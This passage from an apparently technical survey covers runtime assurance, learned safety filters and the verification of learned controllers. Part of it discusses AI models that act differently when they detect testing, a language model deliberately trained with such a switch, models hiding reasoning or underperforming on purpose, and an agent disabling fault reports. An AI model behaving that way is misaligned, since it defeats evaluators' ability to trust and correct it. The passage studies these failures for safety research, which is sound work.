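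### Correcting a command as little as possible

Handing over to a fallback is abrupt. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a second form of runtime assurance, which changes an unsafe command only as much as necessary. Many of these safety filters use a control barrier function h, which marks out a safe set just as the barrier functions in formal verification do: h is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. For the car, leaving out the brake delay, h can be the gap to the obstacle minus the stopping distance:

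h = d − v² ÷ 2b

The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that engineers choose. When h is large, it is allowed to fall quickly, but the limit tightens as h shrinks. When h reaches zero, it is not allowed to fall any further, which keeps the system in the safe set.

For the car, the condition becomes an upper limit on the acceleration u:

u ≤ b(αh ÷ v − 1)

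The table shows the limit at 20 m/s with α = 1 per second, and what the filter does when the learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Gap | h | Highest allowed acceleration | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

In general, the filter picks the allowed command nearest to the proposed one. A constraint layer performs the same projection, but here the allowed set changes with the state. A larger α makes the filter act later and more sharply.

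The car is an easy case, because full braking always satisfies the condition while h is at least zero. It is hard to find any set that an aircraft with limited control power can always stay inside. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids defining the set in advance. Its system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the aircraft's current state. The state counts as safe if the simulated flight respects every limit for a fixed time and ends in a small region where the backup controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely. The smallest margin along that flight serves as h. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails moves gradually from the pilot's command alone, through a mix of the two, to the backup manoeuvre alone.

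Engineers disagree about whether this is better than a plain switch. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favors Simplex for systems with little computing power, because safety filters can flip rapidly between interventions (chatter) and mixtures of two controllers are hard to certify formally.

A shield applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error and, without a shield, would have to try dangerous actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* notes that shields enforce rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this never happens". In the simplest case, engineers model the system as a finite number of states. A program removes the states that break the rule. It then removes any state where no action is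 certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The shield blocks any action that might lead outside the remaining states. For example, suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per step and must never run out of power away from its charger. If it is five steps away with six units left, the shield stops it from moving further away, because it would then be six steps away with five units. The robot can learn freely within these limits, provided the model is correct and small enough to compute.

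### Flight tests

Runtime assurance has a good record with human pilots. Singletary and colleagues describe an automatic system that keeps military jets from flying into the ground. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and, when it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. That system contains no machine learning, and there is much less evidence that runtime assurance works with learned controllers.

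In 2021, Boeing flew a Cessna 208 to demonstrate a learned planner that steers one aircraft around another. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, left the flight data for a separate paper but report that the planner succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated conflicts. They consider a 2% failure rate too high for the planner to work alone and say it needs a safety layer.

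Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes the safety layer that Collins Aerospace built around the network. The layer predicts the paths of both aircraft, assesses plans from the network and a conventional backup planner, and selects one. The scenarios included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network, though Cofer gives no success rates. A verifier also found a real flaw in the network, which did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Supporters of runtime assurance have such cases in mind, since a monitor can guard against a flaw even if training fails to remove it.

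In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a neural network had controlled a small satellite's orientation in orbit. The flight also carried guardrails, which intervene near safety limits, and a watchdog, which detects situations that nobody has verified (AFRL, 2026). Both ran in "shadow mode", meaning engineers could see how they would have responded but they did not protect the satellite, so the flight is better evidence for the network than for the monitors. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) explain that such tests start with low stakes because operators don't trust learned controllers enough to test them widely, and have no reason to trust them without wide testing. Controlling orientation is a fairly safe first test, since the main risks are badly pointed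 solar panels and antennas.

The most demanding test of a monitor used a human pilot. Singletary and colleagues installed Guardrails on a modified F-16 and flew 14 scenarios in five flights, with limits on g-force and altitude and a boundary the aircraft must not cross. The pilot sometimes tried to break the limits, and Guardrails enforced them every time. In principle, a monitor works the same way whether a person or a network supplies the commands, and a pilot trying to break the limits may well be a harder test than a competent network. But a network can change its commands faster and more erratically than a person. Osipychev and colleagues found that connecting their network directly to the vehicle's controller caused oscillations, so they had it supply waypoints instead.

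An AI agent has also flown the same F-16, and DefenseScoop (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. That count doesn't show how well a monitor would have handled a failure. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a more informative test planned for a learned formation-flying autopilot. In some flights, a scripted controller would replace the network so that engineers could test the monitor separately. A human safety pilot would be the final fallback.

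### When the filter is itself learned

The exact set of states from which a system can recover becomes exponentially harder to compute as the number of state variables grows. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) therefore trained networks to estimate this set and used conformal prediction to correct the estimates.

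Their simulated car had to overtake a slower vehicle while another came towards it. The main controller was a simple hand-written program that drove on without avoiding either vehicle, so the learned part was the filter. Each of five networks estimated how safe a state was and came with its own learned fallback. On 10,000 reference states, the researchers measured how much each network overestimated the safety that its fallback achieved. They set a margin large enough to cover 94% of these errors and subtracted it from the network's estimates. The car switched to the fallback when the corrected estimate for the next state was zero or less. They also tested the networks as an ensemble, which switched only if all five predicted danger and then followed the fallback with the highest corrected estimate.

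| Filter | Trials out of 50 with a collision or a departure from the road |
|---|---|
| None | 23 (46%) |
| Worst single network | 11 (22%) |
| Best single network | 1 (2%) |
| Ensemble, choosing the fallback afresh at each step | 2 (4%) |

The filters clearly helped, but 50 trials are too few to rank the best ones. Two failures in 50 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 12%. Tabbara and colleagues emphasise that the ensemble did almost as well as its best member despite including a bad one. That would be useful to an engineer who doesn't know in advance which network is best. However, the ensemble's rule lets one overconfident network keep the main controller in charge.

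The worst network had the largest safety margin, so it switched to its fallback early, often while the car was still far from danger. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the fallback had hardly been trained on such states. Switching earlier should only reduce performance if the fallback is verified, but it can cause accidents if the fallback is learned.

Changing the switching threshold also changes which states the car encounters, so the reference states may no longer be representative. Tabbara and colleagues therefore rerun the full system from new starting points and count the failures. The result supports a sound statistical claim about the simulated conditions, but no longer a containment claim.

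### When the monitor relies on the component's perception

So far the example has assumed that the monitor receives the true gap to the obstacle. In a real car, that figure may come from the same learned detector that guides the controller. If the detector overestimates distances by 10%, the monitor switches at a measured 44 metres when the true gap is 40, and the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. Engineers can allow for an error of known size by raising the threshold to 48.4 metres. But if the detector misses the obstacle, the monitor has no gap to compare with the threshold, so raising it does not help.

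The natural remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors. A radar can measure that something solid is 44 metres ahead without recognising it as a pedestrian, so the monitor's program can be much simpler than the detector's. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception. It warns that copies of a learned component tend to share design faults, and favours different algorithms or kinds of sensor. Even then, failures may not be fully independent, since fog, for example, can affect a camera and a laser scanner together.

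Physical plausibility checks need no extra sensor. If a detector reports a pedestrian 2 metres further left than a tenth of a second ago, the pedestrian would have to be moving at 20 m/s, so at least one report is wrong. A pedestrian who vanishes from an open road between two frames should also raise an alarm. These checks catch sudden errors, but not a detector that misses the same person in every frame.

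### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also try to detect inputs that differ from the training data, such as an overturned lorry or an unusual camera fault, and hand over to the fallback before the component makes a visible mistake. Some detectors measure the distance from an input to known examples. Others compare the outputs of several networks or, like the watchdog that Hobbs and colleagues describe, monitor a network's internal activity.

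The evidence for relying on these detectors is not strong. *GURU* cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that a network's uncertainty estimates get worse under distribution shift, when a monitor most needs them. *GURU* also argues that a model's own confidence shares all the model's blind spots. A detector that reads the network's internal activity may not solve this, because it can't tell the side of a white lorry from bright sky if the network responds to both in the same way.

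False alarms limit these detectors too. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar images and the camera takes ten images a second, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. To reduce that to one every ten hours of driving, the detector must flag only about one familiar image in 360,000, and a threshold that strict will let many unfamiliar images through.

Engineers can measure a detector's false alarm rate on reference data, and conformal prediction can bound it. They can't do the same for missed detections, because they have no representative sample of unforeseen situations. Researchers usually test a detector on another collection of images, which shows only how well it recognises that collection. It seems reasonable to use such a detector as an extra reason to slow down, but not as the only trigger for the fallback.

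### Systems that cannot simply stop

Even a perfect monitor needs a safe action to switch to. A car can usually brake and many drones can hover, but an airliner has to keep flying, and a grid operator who disconnects a power station may cause a blackout. Sometimes no safe action is left. Osipychev and colleagues found that in most of their failed simulations the two aircraft started so close together that the conflict was probably inevitable. Runtime assurance can keep a system in states from which it can recover only if the system starts in one of them.

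The usual answer is to intervene earlier, which makes the system less useful. If the monitor in the car must allow for the vehicle ahead stopping instantly, the car needs a gap of 44 metres on a dry road, or 2.2 seconds of driving. If engineers assume a wet road at all times, it needs 84 metres, or 4.2 seconds. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into that gap and the fallback would brake repeatedly, which is itself dangerous.

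Interventions can also disturb the learned component. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) tested a filter on a simulated drone whose controller kept learning in flight. When the design did not account for the filter's corrections, the controller adapted to counteract them as if they were errors. Its adjustments grew until they reached their limit, which could make the drone less stable.

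*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) simulated drones with degraded satellite navigation and compared two ways of using the same worst-case estimate of where the aircraft might be. The first used a barrier condition to correct the learned controller's actions, which did not measurably improve safety. The second gave the estimate to the controller as an input, which cut near mid-air collisions by 90%. According to the paper, the filter looked only one step ahead and kept interrupting the multi-step avoidance manoeuvres that the controller had learned. An engineer would reasonably choose the second design, but its safety depends on the learned controller responding well, and runtime assurance was supposed to remove the need to verify that.

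## The case that behaviour cannot reveal an internal objective

When safety depends on a learned component, engineers have to judge how it will act in situations they haven't tested, usually from its test results. Some researchers on advanced AI object that even perfect results aren't enough, because two components with different objectives can behave alike in every test and differ afterwards.

Two language-model agents could manage a company's servers with different aims, one to keep the servers working and the other to keep the number of reported faults low. As long as neither can alter the reporting system, both repair faults, and their test records match. If the company later gives them access to that system, the second agent may switch off the reports.

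### Hypotheses that predict the same record

Statisticians call a property identifiable if the available observations determine it uniquely. Suppose a scale shows only the combined weight of two crates. If it reads 10 kilograms, the crates might weigh 3 and 7 or 5 and 5, and weighing them together a thousand more times won't show which. More data reduce random error, but they can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same data.

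Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, a paper also listed as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, applies this idea to objectives. Let θ be a hypothesis about what a component pursues, and let P(D | θ) be the probability that a set of tests produces the record D if θ is true. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent under those tests if

P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every possible record D

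The tests identify θ only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

Bayes' rule shows what this means for someone reading the test results:

P(θ | D) ÷ P(θ′ | D) = [P(θ) ÷ P(θ′)] × [P(D | θ) ÷ P(D | θ′)]

For equivalent hypotheses, the last factor is 1. If engineers thought a good objective was ten times as likely as an equivalent bad one before testing, they should still think it is ten times as likely after a million passed tests. The tests are still useful because they count against every hypothesis that predicts failures.

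Two objectives are equivalent only with respect to a given set of tests, so a new test can distinguish them. For example, a maze with a blue door separates an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red things. Santos-Grueiro gives a similar case for language models. A model that aims to answer truthfully and one that aims to please its users behave the same when the users are right, so evaluators need questions on which the user is predictably wrong.

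### From inverse reinforcement learning to trained agents

The problem first arose in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it is maximising. More than one reward usually fits. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour because it makes all behaviour equally good. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by making assumptions. Santos-Grueiro notes that they typically assume the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how the data is collected.

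In a theoretical 2019 paper on learned optimisation, Hubinger and colleagues raised the same problem for training, because training selects only on behaviour. They also described a more worrying possibility, in which a component with its own objective models the training process and behaves as its trainers want until they can no longer change it.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they call the first empirical demonstrations of a simpler failure, goal misgeneralisation. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent could still play the game,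 but it no longer did what its designers wanted. Under the formal definition, the agent must earn a low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour must be more probable if it is maximising some reward than if it is following a rule that optimises nothing.

In another experiment, an agent earned rewards for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then faced a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered.

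Watching an agent fail doesn't fully identify its objective. The CoinRun agent might have been moving right or heading for the tall wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues favoured the first explanation only after further experiments. They also found that the part of the agent that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different proxies for the coin, so such an agent may not have a single objective.

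### What later training experiments found

More varied training reduces these failures. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin while practising on the changed levels, without any information about rewards there.

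*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a wrong goal can survive ordinary training. Suppose an agent is meant to reach a coin, which lies at the end of the level in all but 1% of training levels. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop with that agent. If the coin is nearly always elsewhere after deployment, the same agent fails nearly every time. The paper proves that such a policy can survive training whenever the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall in average reward that training tolerates.

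They propose training against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that ignores the coin will then keep meeting levels where the coin is somewhere else. If training reduces the agent's worst shortfall to a small amount, its average shortfall in use can't exceed that amount, however the mix of levels changes. In their experiments, current methods of this type did better than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The guarantee also requires that levels that separate the goals be available in training and carry the correct reward, because the adversary can't expose a wrong goal with levels that reward both goals equally.

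Knowledge of the training history can help where tests can't. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, most of them for one object and then for another. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. If A and B are the two objects, their model of the agent's choice is

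P(A before B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

For 89.7% of the object pairs not used in fitting, one score per object was enough to predict which object an agent would choose more often. The agents' behaviour outside training was therefore fairly coherent, though training had not required it. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from the sequence of training tasks. Engineers could use such a model to set the prior odds in Bayes' rule instead of guessing them.

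In the same study, however, preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked, so retraining a component may not remove what it learned earlier. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, the reverse of the yellow-gem result, which suggests that conclusions about one kind of agent don't transfer easily to another. The agents were also trained in toy mazes, a far simpler setting than language model training.

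Test behaviour can fail to reveal how a component makes its decisions, even if the component has no goal. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on test data drawn from the same conditions as the training data. It found that such predictors can behave very differently in use. For example, two obstacle detectors trained on the same photographs might be equally accurate in testing even though one relies on the shape of a pedestrian's legs and the other on the shadow at their feet. Only the first would work on an overcast day, when pedestrians cast no clear shadow.

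### Conditions that tests miss

Random testing can miss a failure that depends on a rare condition. If the condition holds for one input in a million, the probability that 100,000 random tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

Three million tests would reduce this to about 5%. A component that processes ten million inputs a day would encounter the condition about ten times daily.

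Tests will miss behaviour that depends on a condition that never occurs in them, however many tests engineers run. The condition could be a date after the last test, or realistic customer records if the test records looked invented. Someone who controls the training can also plant a condition deliberately, and a theorem on undetectable backdoors shows that testers may have no practical way to find it.

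### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

A component is evaluation-aware, in Santos-Grueiro's sense, if its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. His theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Evaluators observe the component in only a finite set of situations.
2. The component can make its behaviour depend on signs that are correlated with testing.
3. At least two hypotheses about its objective predict the same behaviour in all the tested situations and different behaviour elsewhere.

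Therefore, no test of behaviour within those situations can tell the two hypotheses apart. The probability of any recorded exchange is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the component's responses. Each of these factors is the same under both hypotheses, so the probability of every record is also the same.

The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption, which nearly states the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative and says it is not a universal impossibility result. Evaluators can normally shrink the gap by testing more situations, but evaluation awareness removes this remedy, because a component that can recognise a test will behave well in the added situations too.

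He illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always had visible guardrails in tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always kept to the safe path, while the other took a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails were missing. Over 100,000 episodes, the first agent failed in 0.009% of tests and the second in 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. The paper also describes an agent whose goal is no different but which needs the guardrails to find its way. The theorem applies to that agent too, so it can apply to a component that has no hidden aim or intent to deceive.

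Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. If tests and real uses are equally common, and I measures the information that the available signs carry about which is which (in natural-logarithm units), the probability of any action can differ by at most

√(2I)

If a component reads the signs correctly 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and the limit is 20 percentage points. If it misbehaves whenever the signs point to real use, it will do so in 60% of real cases but also in 40% of tests, so evaluators would notice. To pass the tests, it has to wait for a sign that they almost never contain. Making tests harder to distinguish from real use therefore helps evaluators.

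To show that a current language model can contain such a switch, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to give one of two harmless labels depending on whether its instructions announced an evaluation. On new prompts with the same announcements used in training, the model gave the intended label every time. An evaluator who saw only the evaluation condition would have found the model perfectly compliant.

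When he reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%). It gave neither label in two-thirds of cases, and 959 of the 960 valid labels were the one for evaluations. He takes this as further evidence that behaviour under one kind of test is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. The result also shows that the switch responded to particular wording and barely to the meaning. Because he deliberately trained the switch into the model, the experiment establishes that a model can have one, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training would produce one.

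### Whether current models react to tests

Developers now publish evidence on this in system cards, which describe a new model's safety testing. The cards often use "evaluation awareness" more loosely, to mean that a model recognises a test, whether or not this changes its behaviour.

Anthropic withheld the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The suite gave the model chances to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone, and it often wrote this in all three scenarios. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said it did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind.

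Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more remarks about being tested than in earlier models. But such remarks are an unreliable measure of whether a model suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rise of about 30% in remarks, which Anthropic attributed mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. It also reports that the model's internal activity showed signs of suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that remarks were less of a problem in that model than in the previous one, although other analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it.

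Evidence from outside the developers is similar. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulations where each worked as a research assistant at an AI company. They found no sabotage of safety research, but two models could distinguish the tests from deployment data when prompted.

Whether recognition changes behaviour is harder to establish. The most direct evidence is an experiment, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, in which Anthropic suppressed an internal representation in Opus 4.6 that separates tests from ordinary conversations. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to a rate above unmodified Opus 4.5's but below Sonnet 4.5's. Random changes of the same type had much smaller effects, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the rise. Some of the model's good behaviour in those tests therefore seems to have depended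 on recognising them.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's awareness of tests and reasoning about grading appeared to have only modest effects on its behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical review, argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, Anthropic says that awareness and reasoning about grading are significant and that the model doesn't always express them.

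OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In another test, OpenAI planted an unauthorised shortcut in a set of hacking problems, which Sol tried to exploit in most runs and Astra never did. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of its runs on that test. A model would produce the same record whether it avoided the shortcut because it respects limits or because it expects a grader to check.

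OpenAI has since added to the card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers instructed it to. Reading a model's reasoning therefore gives evaluators less evidence for separating the two explanations.

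### When the objective does not matter

Supporters of formal verification have a strong reply for components without memory. Even if a collision-advisory network had the objective of causing collisions, a proof that it never returns "clear of conflict" for any encounter in a certain region would still hold. The proof works from the network's weights and covers every input in the region, so the theorem's first assumption fails. Those inputs include every real encounter there, so the network can't give safe answers in testing and then return "clear of conflict" for such an encounter in flight.

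This reply works only if the proof includes every input that the output depends on. ACAS Xu meets this condition because its previous advice only selects which of the 45 networks to use. An agent that remembers everything is much harder to cover, because with ten possible inputs at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps.

Santos-Grueiro concedes that behaviour might identify the policy of a severely restricted component, such as one that has no memory and can't represent context. But a lack of memory isn't enough to defeat the argument, whereas the proof over the whole input set does defeat it. The agent that took shortcuts when it saw no guardrails needed no memory, since the cue was in front of it.

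Other safeguards also guarantee a particular property regardless of the component's objective. An exact constraint layer balances a power dispatch for any weights, and a verified monitor and fallback limit any controller they supervise. But a component can still pursue a harmful objective through outputs that the guarantee allows.

### Undecidability and one fixed network

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues more broadly that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly general AI system infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. He defines such a system as one that can carry out any computation and modify itself.

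Part of the argument rests on Rice's theorem, which concerns any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. For example, given any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly if M stops. An algorithm that always detected unsafe programs could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it.

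Gumbau Mezquita also uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to answer the objection that real computers are finite. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. Like Rice's theorem, it concerns a single method that must work for infinitely many cases.

Engineers who verify a learned component are usually checking one network with fixed weights. The network computes each output in a known number of steps, so the halting problem doesn't arise. On a digital computer it also has finitely many possible inputs, so a program could in principle try them all. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite structure is decidable, though it may be intractable.

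The remaining obstacle is computing time. Five 32-bit inputs have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, and checking a billion of them per second would take more than 10²¹ times the age of the universe. Verifiers avoid this by bounding whole regions of inputs at once, as they did for the collision-advisory networks. The general problem is NP-complete, so verifiers probably can't be fast on every network, but it is still decidable.

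Gumbau Mezquita replies that a guarantee for one version of a system doesn't extend to the next if the system modifies itself. He shows that no algorithm can determine for every system whether its next change will preserve safety. Engineers may not need such an algorithm, because they can verify each new version before using it and reject any they cannot verify. This would delay changes and block some safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, which seems fair, but certification already requires these sacrifices for aircraft components.

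### Which components the argument reaches

The argument is weakest when applied to the collision-advisory network. Verifiers can prove that the network satisfies its written properties over whole regions of encounters, and nothing suggests that it searches for ways to achieve a goal. Ordinary underspecification can still affect its behaviour outside those properties.

The argument also mostly doesn't apply to the power-dispatch predictor, because a program can check whether each schedule balances while the system is running. If the predictor behaved well in tests and badly in use, the check would catch any schedule that didn't balance. It would not catch one that balanced but cost far too much, so engineers would have to compare some schedules from actual use with a conventional solver's.

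Underspecification is a more serious problem for the camera-based obstacle detector. The detector probably has no internal objective, but two detectors with the same test record may rely on different features of an image. A proof over all images can't remove this ambiguity, because nobody has a complete specification of what counts as a pedestrian. Tests under new conditions can still expose the difference, and there is no systematic reason to distrust those tests if the detector doesn't react to signs of testing.

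The full argument applies to the language-model agent. Its inputs are open-ended, its behaviour depends on a long history, and no existing proof covers everything it might do. Current models can often recognise tests, and the Opus 4.6 experiment suggests that this recognition sometimes improves their behaviour. An agent could therefore pass every test and still have an objective that would lead it to act differently in use.

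## Does the checked property capture safety?

A proof about a collision-advisory network holds whatever objective the network might have learned, but it covers only the property that engineers wrote down. That property is different from what people in nearby aircraft care about, which is whether there will be a collision. The specification gap is the difference between the written property and what people mean by safety.

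Advocates of proof believe that engineers can specify safety well enough for proofs to be useful, at least for systems they understand well. Critics reply that any property precise enough to prove is a proxy for safety, so a component can satisfy it and still cause harm. The ACAS Xu networks provide evidence for both sides, because researchers had been checking their properties for about five years before anyone searched the full range of speeds and angles for collisions.

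### ACAS Xu in closed loop

Each of Katz and colleagues' ten properties concerns a single advisory. A network may output the correct turn advisory when the intruder is straight ahead, but the turn may come too late, or the next advisory may reverse it. To detect either problem, researchers need a closed-loop analysis of the networks and the motion of both aircraft together.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out such an analysis under assumptions that favoured the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory at once, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one. The networks issue a new advisory every second. A collision means coming within 500 feet of the intruder at the same altitude. The system is safe if no encounter that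 starts more than 60,760 feet away (10 nautical miles, the limit of its operating range) ends in a collision.

Most encounters are harmless, so Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups by position, heading, speed and the last advisory. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. If the last advisory was a weak left turn, for example, the aircraft was then heading 1.5 degrees further to the right.
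3. Run the networks on those earlier states. If they would not have given that advisory, the collision can't have happened in this way, and the search drops the case.
4. Otherwise, go back another second. A search that reaches 60,760 feet has found a complete path from a safe start to a collision. If every path dies out before then, no collision is possible.

Step 3 would normally involve infinitely many states. Bak and Tran avoided this by rounding each state to a grid before it reaches the networks, so a program can run the networks on every grid point. The resulting proof applies only to the rounded system. When the search found a collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding, and if it didn't recur, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this procedure eventually either shows a rounded system is safe or finds a collision with the original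 networks.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that the original networks reproduced. In one case, the aircraft was slow, and the networks ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but it was too late to avoid the collision. In another, the aircraft was moving away from the intruder's path and the networks turned it back into that path. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory flipped from weak left to strong right, which no check of a single advisory could have revealed. The intruder was passing directly behind the aircraft, where the angle that describes the intruder's position jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

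Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is around the speed of sound and faster than most drones can fly. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision. The proof also has a small gap, because it checks the separation between aircraft only once a second. At these speeds, two aircraft that meet head-on can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

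Simulation was misleading about where the danger lay. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft started at different altitudes and were about to lose their vertical separation. Only a few ended in collision, none with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second. An engineer who relied on these results might have concluded that faster aircraft were safe.

The result applies to the neural networks that compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran did not analyse the original lookup table or later versions, or estimate how often the dangerous encounters occur in real traffic. Engineers usually judge such systems by whether they reduce the total number of near-collisions, and a system can do so while causing a few that would not otherwise have happened.

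Critics can fairly call the ten properties a proxy for safety, but a formal method exposed the problem, and the better specification, "never come within 500 feet at the same altitude", can be stated in one line. For this component, people had written down much of what safety means but had mostly checked something easier. The collisions occurred even under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors and a predictable intruder, so they reveal a real fault. A proof of safety under those assumptions would have been less informative, because the system could still fail when the intruder turns.

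### The obstacle detector

A camera-based obstacle detector has no such one-line specification, or any complete one. Bensalem and colleagues point out that people sometimes label the same image differently, so even the best possible classifier would make some errors. A complete specification would have to define whether a reflection in a shop window or an arm sticking out from behind a van counts as a pedestrian. Engineers can set a limit on the error rate, but this doesn't specify which errors are acceptable.

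Verifiers usually check local robustness to small pixel changes instead. This is a reasonable requirement for sensor noise and some deliberate attacks, but as a substitute for recognising pedestrians it is both too narrow and too broad. If a white sleeve with a brightness of 200 meets a dark coat with a brightness of 30, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes the value at that edge by 170 steps. A person would hardly notice the shift, but typical proofs allow changes of only two or eight steps. If a distant pedestrian at night is only five steps brighter than the road, a range of eight steps includes images in which the pedestrian has vanished, and the robustness property still requires the detector to report one.

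With a generative model of images, engineers can specify more meaningful changes by describing the scene instead of the pixels. Such a model turns a few numbers into a realistic picture. For the network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway, the numbers could be the true distance, the aircraft's heading and the brightness of the sky. Engineers can join the generative model to the network and try to prove that the estimate is within a metre of the true distance for every combination of these numbers.

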